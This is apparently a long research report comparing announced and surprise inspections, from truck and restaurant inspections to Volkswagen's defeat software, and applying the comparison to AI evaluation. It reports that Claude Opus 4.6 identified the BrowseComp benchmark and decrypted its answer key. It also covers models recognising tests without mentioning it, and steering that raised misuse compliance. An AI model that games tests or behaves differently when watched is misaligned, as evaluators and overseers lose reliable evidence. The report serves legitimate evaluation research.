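Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stronger protocol. They are concerned about researchers who use a language model to take measurements, such as labels for thousands of documents, and adjust it until the results support their hypothesis. Under the protocol, researchers refine their procedure on current models, register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run the actual study on the first eligible model to come out. Because they could not use that model before registering, they cannot have tuned the procedure to it.

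Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. A dishonest researcher might want to show that AI wrote many of the reviews, or that a diet introduced between the two days had worked.

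The team ran 11 configurations, which differed in prompt, settings and format, on 20 models from four developers. One prompt included a hint that polished wording might be a sign of AI. Whenever a configuration produced the false result on one model, the team checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
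| Rate that counts as a successful manipulation | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Successful manipulations | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

The team had seen most of these results before settling on its method, so it then followed its own advice and registered the study on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

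Many of the successful manipulations were probably luck, particularly with the food diaries. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. About a quarter of all the food-diary results reached 53%, and the share was hardly higher, at 27%, among configurations that had just worked on the previous model. Thomas and colleagues set the 53% bar low on purpose to detect small shifts. They note that a result would need to reach 59% to be statistically significant; only two of the 44 did.

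Stopping researchers from exploiting a lucky configuration is still useful, since much p-hacking works that way. There is less evidence on prompts that push every model the same way. Such prompts may exist, because with the peer reviews, 26% of the successful manipulations worked again on the next model, while 12% of all results met the threshold.

Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who tries to get around the protocol. If the researcher registers the configuration with the most extreme result on the current model, or the one that has worked most often on models so far, at least 60% of the manipulations still fail on the next model. If the researcher accepts models from only one developer, at least half fail, though these samples are small. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the team's registration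 could be manipulated by at least one of the 11 configurations.

The protocol appears to place only a modest burden on honest researchers. When the team built a real effect into the food diaries, the next model detected it about as often as a second run on the same model did. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible model. However, both tasks had only 100 items with two possible answers each, and Thomas and colleagues have not tested the protocol on longer answers or other kinds of analysis. A researcher could also register many plans in private and reveal only the one that worked. Some registers make this harder by blocking near-duplicate plans or making every plan public after a time.

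The protocol restrains the researcher but not the developer, who may already be training the next model when the plan is published. Developers have little reason to care how their models label food diaries, but they have more reason to care about the results of a safety evaluation. A developer that finds the evaluation's prompts in a public register could train on them before release. Keeping the registration private until the test is over would remove most of that risk.

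An evaluator also cannot use the protocol to decide whether a particular model is safe to release, because the protocol applies to whichever model comes next. The UK institute approves its plan before it gets access to a model, which offers similar protection for release decisions, except that the institute does not fix the prompts in advance.

### Open code, speed and free exploration

Vaccaro argues that rerunning an experiment from its published code only repeats what the researchers chose to report. Many AI researchers would say that publishing code is a better safeguard than registering a plan, and one their field already has. But if researchers tried 40 prompts and published the code for one, the code will reproduce that result without revealing the other 39. Other people could try different prompts, but reviewers rarely have the time, and each attempt costs money. Evaluators of dangerous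 abilities often cannot publish their code or tasks.

The publishing schedule is a more practical obstacle. Gundersen, in an older column for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, found that none of the 20 top-ranked AI journals offered registered reports. AI researchers publish mostly at annual conferences with a single deadline, which leaves no time for reviews both before and after the experiment. Gundersen nevertheless concluded that journals should offer registered reports. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, reported that AI conferences and journals still did not require preregistration, and that two workshops on it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had attracted few submissions.

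Another worry is that a fixed plan will stop researchers from following up surprises. This matters most in red-teaming, where testers attack a model in any way they can think of. Both Vaccaro and Carro and colleagues broadly answer that researchers may explore as they like if they label the results as exploratory and explain any changes to the plan.

Whether red-teaming needs a registered plan depends on what the testers claim. If they find a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, anyone they trust with the prompt can confirm that it works, whether or not they planned to try it. If they find nothing, readers need to know how hard they looked. The testers could register the number of people, the hours and the kinds of attack, and still devise the individual attacks during the test.

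### Tests that allow for changes of plan

Some statistical methods remain valid even if the evaluator changes the plan halfway. With an ordinary significance test, an evaluator who checks the p-value after every answer and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will eventually find a "significant" failure even in a model with nothing wrong. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating the audit as a series of bets.

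Suppose a model is supposed to answer at least 90% of questions correctly in every sizeable group of users or topics. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the model will do worse. In one simple version, each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 3 and each right answer multiplies it by 7/9. If the model is right exactly 90% of the time, the expected multiplier is:

0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1

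The auditor therefore cannot expect to make money from a model that meets the standard. For such a model, the chance that the stake will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. Four wrong answers among the first nine would bring the stake to about 23, and the auditor could stop there and report a failure with the usual 5% risk of error. The auditor may also switch to a different group of questions before any answer. In experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 answers.

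This approach suits red-teaming better than a fixed plan does, but an auditor who looks for weak spots learns nothing about the model's average score. A second test, run alongside the first, can show that this auditor's search did not lead to a failure, but that is weak evidence about the model unless the auditor is good at finding failures. The auditor must also set the 90% standard in advance, and can still run several audits and publish only one.

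## How organisations respond to announced and surprise inspections

A registered plan limits what the tester can do, but an organisation that knows about the test in advance can change its conduct before the test begins. Regulators have long faced this problem when they inspect restaurants, hospitals and trucks. A business with notice may fix its faults, hide them for a day or avoid the inspector, and researchers have measured how often each happens.

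### When announcing patrols deters more speeding

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear compared setting an exam with deterring drivers from speeding. In a simple version of his model, the police can patrol ten of a road's 100 stretches. A patrol catches every speeder on its stretch, and the fine is 200.

Suppose the police patrol ten of 100 stretches of road, and the fine for speeding is 200. If they keep the locations secret, a driver who speeds on any one stretch has a 10% chance of a fine, so the expected fine is 0.10 × 200 = 20. If they announce the locations, the fine is certain on the ten patrolled stretches and impossible on the other 90. Which policy works better depends on how much drivers gain from speeding.

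| Value of speeding on one stretch | Stretches without speeding if locations are secret | Stretches without speeding if locations are announced |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 10 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 |

More generally, suppose there are N stretches and P patrols, the fine is F, and speeding on one stretch is worth v. Announcing the locations works better when v lies between the expected fine and the full fine:

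F × P ÷ N < v < F

If v is below this range, secrecy works better, because even a small chance of a fine stops everyone. If v is above it, neither policy stops anyone.

The result assumes that drivers know how many patrols there are, even if they don't know where, and that they treat a 10% chance of losing 200 as equal to losing 20. It also assumes that speeding does the same harm on every stretch, that drivers can't avoid the patrolled stretches, and that they speed up again as soon as they pass a patrol.

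Real drivers also differ in how much they gain from speeding. Secrecy stops those who gain less than 20 on the whole road, while announcement stops all drivers on only a tenth of it, provided that nobody gains more than 200. Secrecy therefore prevents more speeding if over 10% of drivers gain less than 20 from speeding.

In an exam, the topics on the syllabus are like the stretches of road, and the questions are like the patrols. Students who find learning very hard may give up if any topic could come up, so Lazear recommends telling them exactly what the test requires. Students who learn easily will study the whole syllabus if the questions are secret, but only part of it if they know the questions.

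The police can also announce part of the plan, for example that all ten patrols are somewhere on the first 66 stretches. The chance of a fine there rises to about 15%, and the expected fine to just over 30. Drivers who value speeding at 30 will slow down on all 66 stretches, compared with ten if they knew the exact locations and none if they knew nothing. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) similarly shows that occasional periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime.

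### Truck inspection blitzes

Roadside truck inspections in the United States come close to the conditions under which announcing inspections works better in the model. Truckers can go years without an inspection, so the expected penalty for a worn brake on an ordinary day is low. The government also runs four intensive inspection campaigns a year. *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz* (Gordon, 2022) reports that the dates of three of them are announced months ahead. During the best known, International Roadcheck, inspectors examine about 60,000 trucks in three days.

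The Canadian Trucking Alliance's *Announced Truck Inspection Campaigns Make Lasting Gains* describes a study by Andrew Balthrop and Alex Scott of nearly 10 million truck inspections from 2012 to 2016. Large firms improved the most. Gordon reports that an announced campaign on equipment reduced maintenance violations by 1.8% over about two months. A campaign on drivers' compliance with rules such as working-hour limits reduced violations of those rules by 1.2%, but only for two weeks. Surprise campaigns changed neither compliance nor avoidance, according to a passage from the study in Trucknews' *Announced truck inspection blitzes make lasting gains, researchers say*.

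Some truckers took the week of Roadcheck off. In an interview for FreightWaves' *The ‘ingenious strategy’ behind most truckers’ least favorite week of the year*, Balthrop estimated that about 5% fewer one-truck businesses than usual were on the road. Gordon puts the share that stay home at 14–16%, without explaining the difference. Older trucks were more likely to be off the road, which suggests that the campaign missed some of the vehicles that most needed inspection. Large fleets cannot stop work for three days, and the largest 1% of carriers accounted for 59% of truck miles in 2016. Balthrop and Scott therefore support announcing most campaigns.

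The improvement is small, however. Firms had months of notice, but inspectors still took 16.5% of the vehicles they checked in 2021 out of service. Balthrop estimates that the inspections in one Roadcheck cost around $10 million, roughly the value that US economists assign to saving one life. He thinks the campaign would need to save a couple of lives to be worthwhile once delays and firms' own costs are included.

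### Food inspections that restaurants could foresee

Notice had a less welcome effect in three studies by the economist Matthew Makofske on food inspections. The first two used unintended notice in Los Angeles and Las Vegas. Inspectors there don't announce their visits, but they often inspect several kitchens in the same hotel, casino or food court on one day, so once they enter the first kitchen, the others can guess that they are next.

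*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) analysed 9,545 inspections of 1,913 food establishments in Los Angeles. It compared each establishment's results on days when it was the only one inspected at its site with its results on days when inspectors visited several there. Establishments had 7.75% more violations when inspected alone, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. These figures probably understate the effect of surprise, because the first establishment inspected on a day of several inspections also had no warning, and the data did not show which one that was.

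*Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used the starting times in the Las Vegas records to identify which restaurant at a site was inspected first. Across 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants, a restaurant received 21% more penalty points when it was inspected first than when it was inspected later. It also had 31% more critical violations, the category most directly linked to illness. Later inspections began an average of 84 minutes after the inspector arrived at the site.

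Makofske separated the faults by how quickly staff could correct them. A manager can remind cooks to wash their hands within minutes, and violations like this were 26% more common when the restaurant was inspected first. Staff cannot replace a refrigerator or get rid of mice in 84 minutes, and for such faults the difference was about 5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If inspectors had been more tired later in the day, or had chosen to start with the worst kitchens, both groups of faults should have shown a difference. The effect also remained when Makofske limited the comparison to the first hours of inspectors' shifts.

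The third study suggests that regular notice can also make conduct worse between inspections. In May 2020, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting kitchens in hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video, at prearranged times. Other food businesses continued to receive surprise visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared 505 establishments that had video inspections with 9,663 that did not.

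An inspector on a video call may miss a dirty floor, so Makofske first looked at five types of violation that staff had to rule out on camera with a thermometer or test strips. Inspectors found 53% fewer of these by video than before, relative to the trend in other establishments, and the decrease disappeared when surprise visits resumed. On the first surprise visit after the video period, they found 28% more violations in total than the average before that period.

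Makofske attributes that increase to staff relaxing because they no longer feared a surprise visit. This is plausible, but the pandemic also put unusual strain on hospitals and nursing homes. Comparing them with other food businesses cannot fully remove the effect of problems that were worse in hospitals, such as staff shortages.

### Restaurants that received notice and advice

Two other American health departments saw fewer violations after they announced inspections. In 2010 the Salt Lake Valley Health Department randomly assigned 63 restaurants to announced inspections and 59 to the usual surprise visits, and inspected each restaurant four times. *Examination of the Association Between Announced Restaurant Inspections and Inspection Scores* (2011) tracked five common critical violations and found significant reductions in two of them among restaurants given notice. Their odds of a citation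 fell by 89% for poor personal hygiene and 81% for dirty equipment. The odds did not change significantly for restaurants inspected by surprise.

These effects are very large for a trial of this size, so the exact figures deserve caution. Staff can also improve hygiene and clean equipment shortly before a visit, so fewer citations are better evidence of lasting change if the difference persists when inspectors later arrive without notice.

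In *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*, Reske, Jenkins and colleagues looked for such lasting change in 1,314 Minneapolis inspections from 2001 to 2003. From June 2002, the city alternated announced and surprise visits. At an announced visit, the inspector interviewed the manager at length about the hazards in that kitchen before making the usual tour.

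Reske and colleagues compared 343 surprise restaurant inspections before an announced visit with 157 afterwards. Managers lacked knowledge of how to prevent foodborne disease in 43% of the inspections before the visit and 30% of those after it. Inspections that found a risk of cross-contamination, for instance from raw meat to salad, fell from 20% to 9%. Neither figure changed significantly in restaurants that had no announced visit. Five other types of critical violation showed no significant change. Four less serious types became rarer, but this also happened in the restaurants without announced visits.

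The Minneapolis restaurants that received announced visits were not chosen at random. They started with more violations than the others in several categories, and some might have improved anyway. The inspector's advice may also have mattered more than the notice. A surprise visit followed by the same interview might have worked just as well, although the manager could have been out or busy serving lunch.

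Complaints of foodborne illness also rose after the announced visits, from 14.6 to 24.9 a month per 1,000 restaurants. Reske and colleagues suggest that managers had learned to report illness, and note that the restaurants with announced visits tended to be larger. Size helps explain why these restaurants had more complaints than others, but it explains the increase over time less well. The city had too few confirmed outbreaks to show whether its food had become safer.

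Some regulators are still choosing to announce inspections. In December 2025, Northern Nevada Public Health said it planned to announce annual inspections of restaurants with complex cooking, and of pools, hotels and tattoo parlours (*NNPH to launch pilot program in 2026 featuring announced annual inspections*, 2025). The agency expects notice to ensure that trained staff and records are available. It will still investigate complaints and re-inspect without notice.

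### A randomised trial in Danish hospitals

Most of the world's hospital accreditation programmes give hospitals six to twelve months' notice of an inspection. Denmark's accreditation body tested surprise inspections in 2014 and 2015, in a trial described in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017). The accreditation body invited all 30 of the country's public hospitals, and 23 took part. Each of these hospitals received the date of a meeting at which inspectors would present their findings, and assumed that the inspection would take place in the two days before. Inspectors came on those days at 11 randomly chosen hospitals, and about three months earlier at the other 12.

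The inspectors made 16,202 checks against 113 standards. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.5% of checks with notice and 96.0% without. After adjustment for the mix of standards, the rate was 0.6 percentage points lower without notice (95% confidence interval, 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher). Ehlers and colleagues had expected surprise inspections to double the rate of lapses, from 5% to 10%, and the trial gives strong evidence against an effect that large.

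The study cannot rule out a smaller difference. Lapses occurred in 3.5% of checks with notice, so if surprise inspections had uncovered a fifth more lapses, roughly the increase in penalty points in Las Vegas, the difference would have been about 0.7 percentage points. The hospitals also had little reason to prepare, because the organisers had agreed not to publish the results or use them for accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who were given notice may have chosen to do nothing.

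Other countries have moved away from long notice without waiting for clear evidence. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* reports that the main US accreditation body switched to surprise visits in 2006, on the premise that this was the right thing to do. Australia made short notice compulsory for all hospitals after a trial in 2017. Short notice can mean 48 hours, which lets a hospital arrange for the right staff to be present but leaves little time to rewrite procedures.

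### Why notice helps in some cases and hides faults in others

The studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Makofske measured the effect of notice on what inspectors in Los Angeles and Las Vegas found during the inspection itself. Balthrop and Scott measured violations in the weeks around the inspection, and Reske and colleagues measured them at later visits. Notice can make a single inspection less accurate and still leave trucks or kitchens safer for a while.

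Suppose a restaurant has a cook who rarely washes his hands and a refrigerator that is too warm. With an hour's notice, the manager can warn the cook, who may go back to his old habits the next day. The inspector will miss a real danger, and diners will gain almost nothing. With a month's notice, the manager can also replace the refrigerator. The inspector will find nothing wrong with it, but diners will be safer for years.

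The truck study shows the same difference. The improvement in maintenance lasted about two months, compared with two weeks for drivers' compliance. Repairs remain in place after a campaign ends, but drivers can return to excessive hours immediately.

Whether surprise visits continue also matters. Truckers could still face an inspection at any time of year, and restaurants in Minneapolis knew an unannounced visit would follow the announced one. In Maricopa County, scheduled video calls replaced surprise visits altogether, and the kitchens were worse when inspectors returned.

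A regulator that mainly wants to improve conduct can reasonably announce inspections if the necessary repairs are slow and lasting. If it needs to know how an organisation behaves on an ordinary day, surprise inspections are safer, particularly when staff can conceal a fault quickly and have a lot to lose.

In May 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced more surprise inspections of foreign factories that make food and medicines for Americans. American factories already received surprise visits, whereas foreign ones often had weeks to prepare. The agency said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though the foreign factories had been warned. That comparison doesn't show how many problems factories hid because they had notice, since foreign and American factories may differ in other ways. But when a factory has weeks to prepare, inspectors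 may never see the falsified records or dirty equipment that would keep a drug off the market.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen automated its preparation for a predictable test. American regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, with the wheels on rollers and the driver following a published sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected these conditions. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

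Volkswagen sold cars with software that switched the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road. The cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and driving them on ordinary roads, conditions that the software did not treat as a test. Both Volkswagens far exceeded the legal emissions limit, although the same models had passed in the laboratory.

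Volkswagen's preparation lasted only as long as the test and could be repeated at no cost, so it did not benefit drivers or people living near roads. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the agency told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions resembling normal driving, but officials declined to describe the tests. Carmakers still knew the legal limits and the standard laboratory procedure, but they could no longer be sure that a car that passed the procedure would not be tested further.

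### Publishing the Federal Reserve's stress tests

Banks and their regulators disagree about how much information about a test can safely be released in advance. Each year the US Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and uses the estimate to set how much capital they must hold against losses. It has long published the scenario, including the assumed rise in unemployment and fall in house prices, but for years it only partly described the models it uses to estimate the losses.

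Officials who favour secrecy fear that banks would exploit errors in the models. Suppose a model predicts losses of 4% on one type of loan and 6% on another, when the true figure for both is 5%. A bank that knows this can switch to the first type and reduce its capital requirement without becoming any safer. If every large bank does the same, they will all lose money at the same time when those loans go bad.

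Banks reply that they cannot plan because their requirements change from year to year for reasons they cannot check. If the Federal Reserve published its models, outside experts could also find errors in them, which it could then correct. In December 2024 several banking associations sued, arguing that the law required the Federal Reserve to seek public comment on its models and scenarios.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its bank stress test models in full and inviting comments on both the models and each year's scenarios before using them. Governor Michael Barr dissented, warning that banks could game the test. As a safeguard, the proposal would base the test on banks' accounts from the end of September, before the draft scenarios came out, so a bank could not rearrange its loans to suit that year's scenario. It could still adapt to the published models, which change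 less from year to year.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to keep banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027, so that it could consider the comments and correct any faults in the models before using them to set new requirements.

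## How developers and models adapt to tests they can foresee

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but AI models can acquire a similar ability without anyone intending it. Advance information about a test can help a model in three ways. The developer can tune the model to the test. The model can encounter test items in its training data or through a web search during the test, which is called contamination. It can also recognise that it is being tested, from how the test is written or from descriptions of such tests. Tuning and contamination require someone to have released the method or the items, but recognition may not require any announcement.

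### Tuning a model to a known benchmark

Developers know many benchmarks years ahead, because the same ones keep appearing in system cards. Some tuning is open and intended. The ARC-AGI benchmarks ask a model to work out the hidden rule that turns one grid into another. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, publishes some puzzles for practice and scores models on others that it keeps private. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses that the company trained the model on the public puzzles for ARC-AGI-1 but did not train it specifically for ARC-AGI-2. On the private puzzles, the model scored 94% on ARC-AGI-1 and 69% on ARC-AGI-2. Readers comparing these scores need to know that the model had practised only for ARC-AGI-1, although the gap doesn't measure the benefit of practice, because ARC-AGI-2 is also harder.

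A developer can also tune the prompt without changing the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. When Anthropic told the model to use its tools as much as possible and to write its own tests first, the score rose to 81.4%. Anthropic disclosed both figures and put the lower one in its summary table.

A model that has practised on thousands of coding problems may become better at fixing bugs for all its users. If it was trained on the 500 test problems, it may have learned little more than those 500 answers, like Lazear's students who knew the exam questions. A high score on public test problems doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the developer trained on the test problems on purpose.

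### How test items enter the training data

Developers train models on vast amounts of web text, and benchmark writers often take questions from the web or post them there. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how medical exam questions spread through revision websites, question banks and forums. Any of these pages may end up in a later model's training data, and the model can then repeat the answer from memory.

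Developers try to filter test items out of their training data, but Anthropic admits this is "not an exact science". Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the result. Students sat that exam in February 2025, and Anthropic's web data for the model ran to May.

Someone with access to the training data can search it for long passages that match the test items, though this misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders, who rarely have that access, can compare the model's score on the public items with its score on new ones written after the developer collected the training data. If the new items are equally hard, a much lower score on them suggests that the model had an advantage on the old ones.

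### Old questions and fresh questions

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) makes this comparison for BrowseComp, a public OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The researchers commissioned 335 new questions in the same style. Each depends on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days, such as the result of a minor sports match. The researchers discarded any question a human checker could solve within half an hour.

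Without web access, every model tested got less than 2% of the new questions right. One model, MiniMax M2.5, scored 44.5% on BrowseComp without web access, where a question counted as correct if any of four attempts succeeded. With web access, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about as much effort for both sets, so the new questions were probably not much harder.

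Contamination accounts for an unknown part of that gap. A model that has never seen a BrowseComp question may still be able to answer it from its other training data. In a further experiment, the researchers removed everything that supported the right answer from a fixed collection of documents, then let models search it. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they couldn't search at all. They apparently guessed from memory, searched for confirmation and often abandoned correct guesses when they found none. A high score on the old questions therefore overstated how well these models search, even if nobody had trained them on the test.

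### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can also come across the answers while it is taking the test. Wang and colleagues looked for such cases on six medical benchmarks, mainly with an agent called Tongyi Deep Research, which records every search and page it visits. They checked for three kinds of leak:

- search results from websites that host benchmarks or exam questions, which they detected from the web addresses
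- pages that contain the question or its source but not the answer, which they detected by measuring the longest stretch of text that the page and the question had in common
- pages that give the answer as well, which a second language model identified.

On one hand-labelled benchmark, the check for leaked answers caught 83% of them and raised no false alarms.

The agent opened a page containing the answer on nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark, and on roughly 1% to 8% of those in the other five benchmarks. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. The inflation is small partly because the agent would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway.

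The estimate assumes that questions with and without leaks are equally difficult, which is doubtful. On MedQA, the agent did worse on questions where its searches turned up benchmark or exam websites (88% correct, against 93% for the rest), perhaps because it searches longer on hard questions. If so, the method would understate the inflation. Leaks may also be more common with commercial products. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, while Tongyi did so for under 3%.

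The 4% is much smaller than the 25 to 40 points in *LiveBrowseComp* because Wang and colleagues counted only what the agent found during the test. *LiveBrowseComp* used fresh questions, which also kept the models from relying on what they remembered.

### The model that identified BrowseComp

In early 2026 Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had searched for the answers to a test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* summarises the company's account. Anthropic was running the model on BrowseComp, with one agent directing several others. On two of the 1,266 questions, after hundreds of failed searches, the model inferred from the question's odd specificity that it might come from a benchmark. It went through known benchmarks, ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions, and identified BrowseComp.

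OpenAI had encrypted the answers, but the decryption key was in publicly available code. The model wrote a program to decrypt them, found a usable copy of the file on another site and decrypted all the answers. In one case it then confirmed the answer with an ordinary search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly. It tried the same approach on 16 more questions but failed for technical reasons.

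Anthropic did not treat this as an alignment failure, since it had not restricted how the model could search. According to the Anthropic system card, an improved check flagged 11 answers in the multi-agent run that the model had reached by unintended means. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and repeated those questions, and the model got eight of them right. The overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

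The model became suspicious because of the question's wording, although nobody had told it that it was taking BrowseComp. It could identify the benchmark and obtain the answers only because both were online. The UK AISI also detects models trying to cheat in its own evaluations, and it reports its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

### Ways of measuring evaluation awareness

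*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test, called evaluation awareness, from whether the model mentions the test and whether it acts on that recognition. A model could do each of these to a different degree, so researchers measure them in different ways.

The most direct way to find out whether models can recognise a test is to ask them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project that included AISI researchers, showed 12 models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Of the transcripts, 413 came from evaluations, drawn from 13 benchmarks and other sources, and 333 came from real conversations and coding sessions. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether somebody needed the output or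 was only going to score it. If four of five answers pointed to an evaluation, the transcript scored 0.8.

The team summarised each model's results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each of the three commercial families had the highest AUROC. Haiku is a smaller model than Opus, so size may explain part of the rise among Anthropic's models. The four open models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81.

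Small choices of method affected these results. A fixed set of questions chosen because it worked well on one model could understate another model's ability by up to 0.08. The choice of model in the real conversations also mattered, because every model tested judged those involving Claude to be more natural. Coding and other agent work made up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the evaluations, so a model might have scored above chance partly by recognizing the type of task.

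Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model would think about the question during a test, or act on the answer.

### What models represent and what they write

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search that text for remarks such as "this looks like a test". The rate of such remarks varies widely. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the rate in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found a rate below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*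 (2026) also reports an extremely low rate, and warns that models may sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it.

AISI's results for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in the system card, illustrate that warning. AISI compared the model with two predecessors on simulated tasks in AI safety research:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
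| Picked the evaluation out of a pair of conversations, when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as an evaluation, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at telling tests from real use, but an evaluator who only counted remarks would have concluded that it was the least aware.

A third method is to examine the model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the other party was a real user or an evaluator, and recorded the average difference in internal activity. Used as a linear probe, this difference separated items in an honesty benchmark from real chats in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. In the two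 models whose training stages they could examine, the distinction was already present after the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and became clearer with training to follow instructions.

The models' written output rarely showed awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses from each model and had GPT-5.4 rate them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The strength of the internal signal on a given prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

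That low rate depends on how the researchers asked for the ratings. They told GPT-5.4 to choose the lower category when in doubt. When it instead rated responses from 0 to 100, it scored between 57% and 67% of those from the two fully trained Olmo models (out of six models) above zero, and most of these near the top of the scale. Internal signals and ratings barely correlated on either scale, but the claim that models hardly ever mention being tested is less secure than the low rate suggests.

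### Apollo declines to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Evaluation awareness led Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar risks, to decline to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Its preliminary tests found no serious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being evaluated. According to a statement that Apollo helped to write for the system card, Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. Apollo asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model.

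Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February. Apollo therefore had less than two weeks, and with more time it might have built tests that were harder for the model to recognise. AISI had only three working days with the model, but it reported its results and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have affected them. Apollo saw the model remark on testing frequently, while AISI saw this in 2.3% of interactions, presumably because they used different scenarios.

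### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Apollo's decision makes sense only if recognising a test may change how a model behaves. Researchers can check this with steering, which means intervening in the model's internal activity during a test. They subtract the pattern associated with being tested and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic suppressed four such patterns in Opus 4.6, along with several unrelated ones for comparison. Suppressing one of the four, the contrast between "testing" and "conversation", made the model moderately more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Its overall rate of misaligned behaviour rose above that of unmodified Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. The other three patterns had much smaller effects. In scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone or sabotage research,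 misconduct stayed near zero whichever pattern Anthropic suppressed.

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous knowledge. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested did not significantly change its score on two sets of biology questions, and a review of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests found no explicit case of deliberate failure. Anthropic cautions that the review could have missed a subtle attempt.

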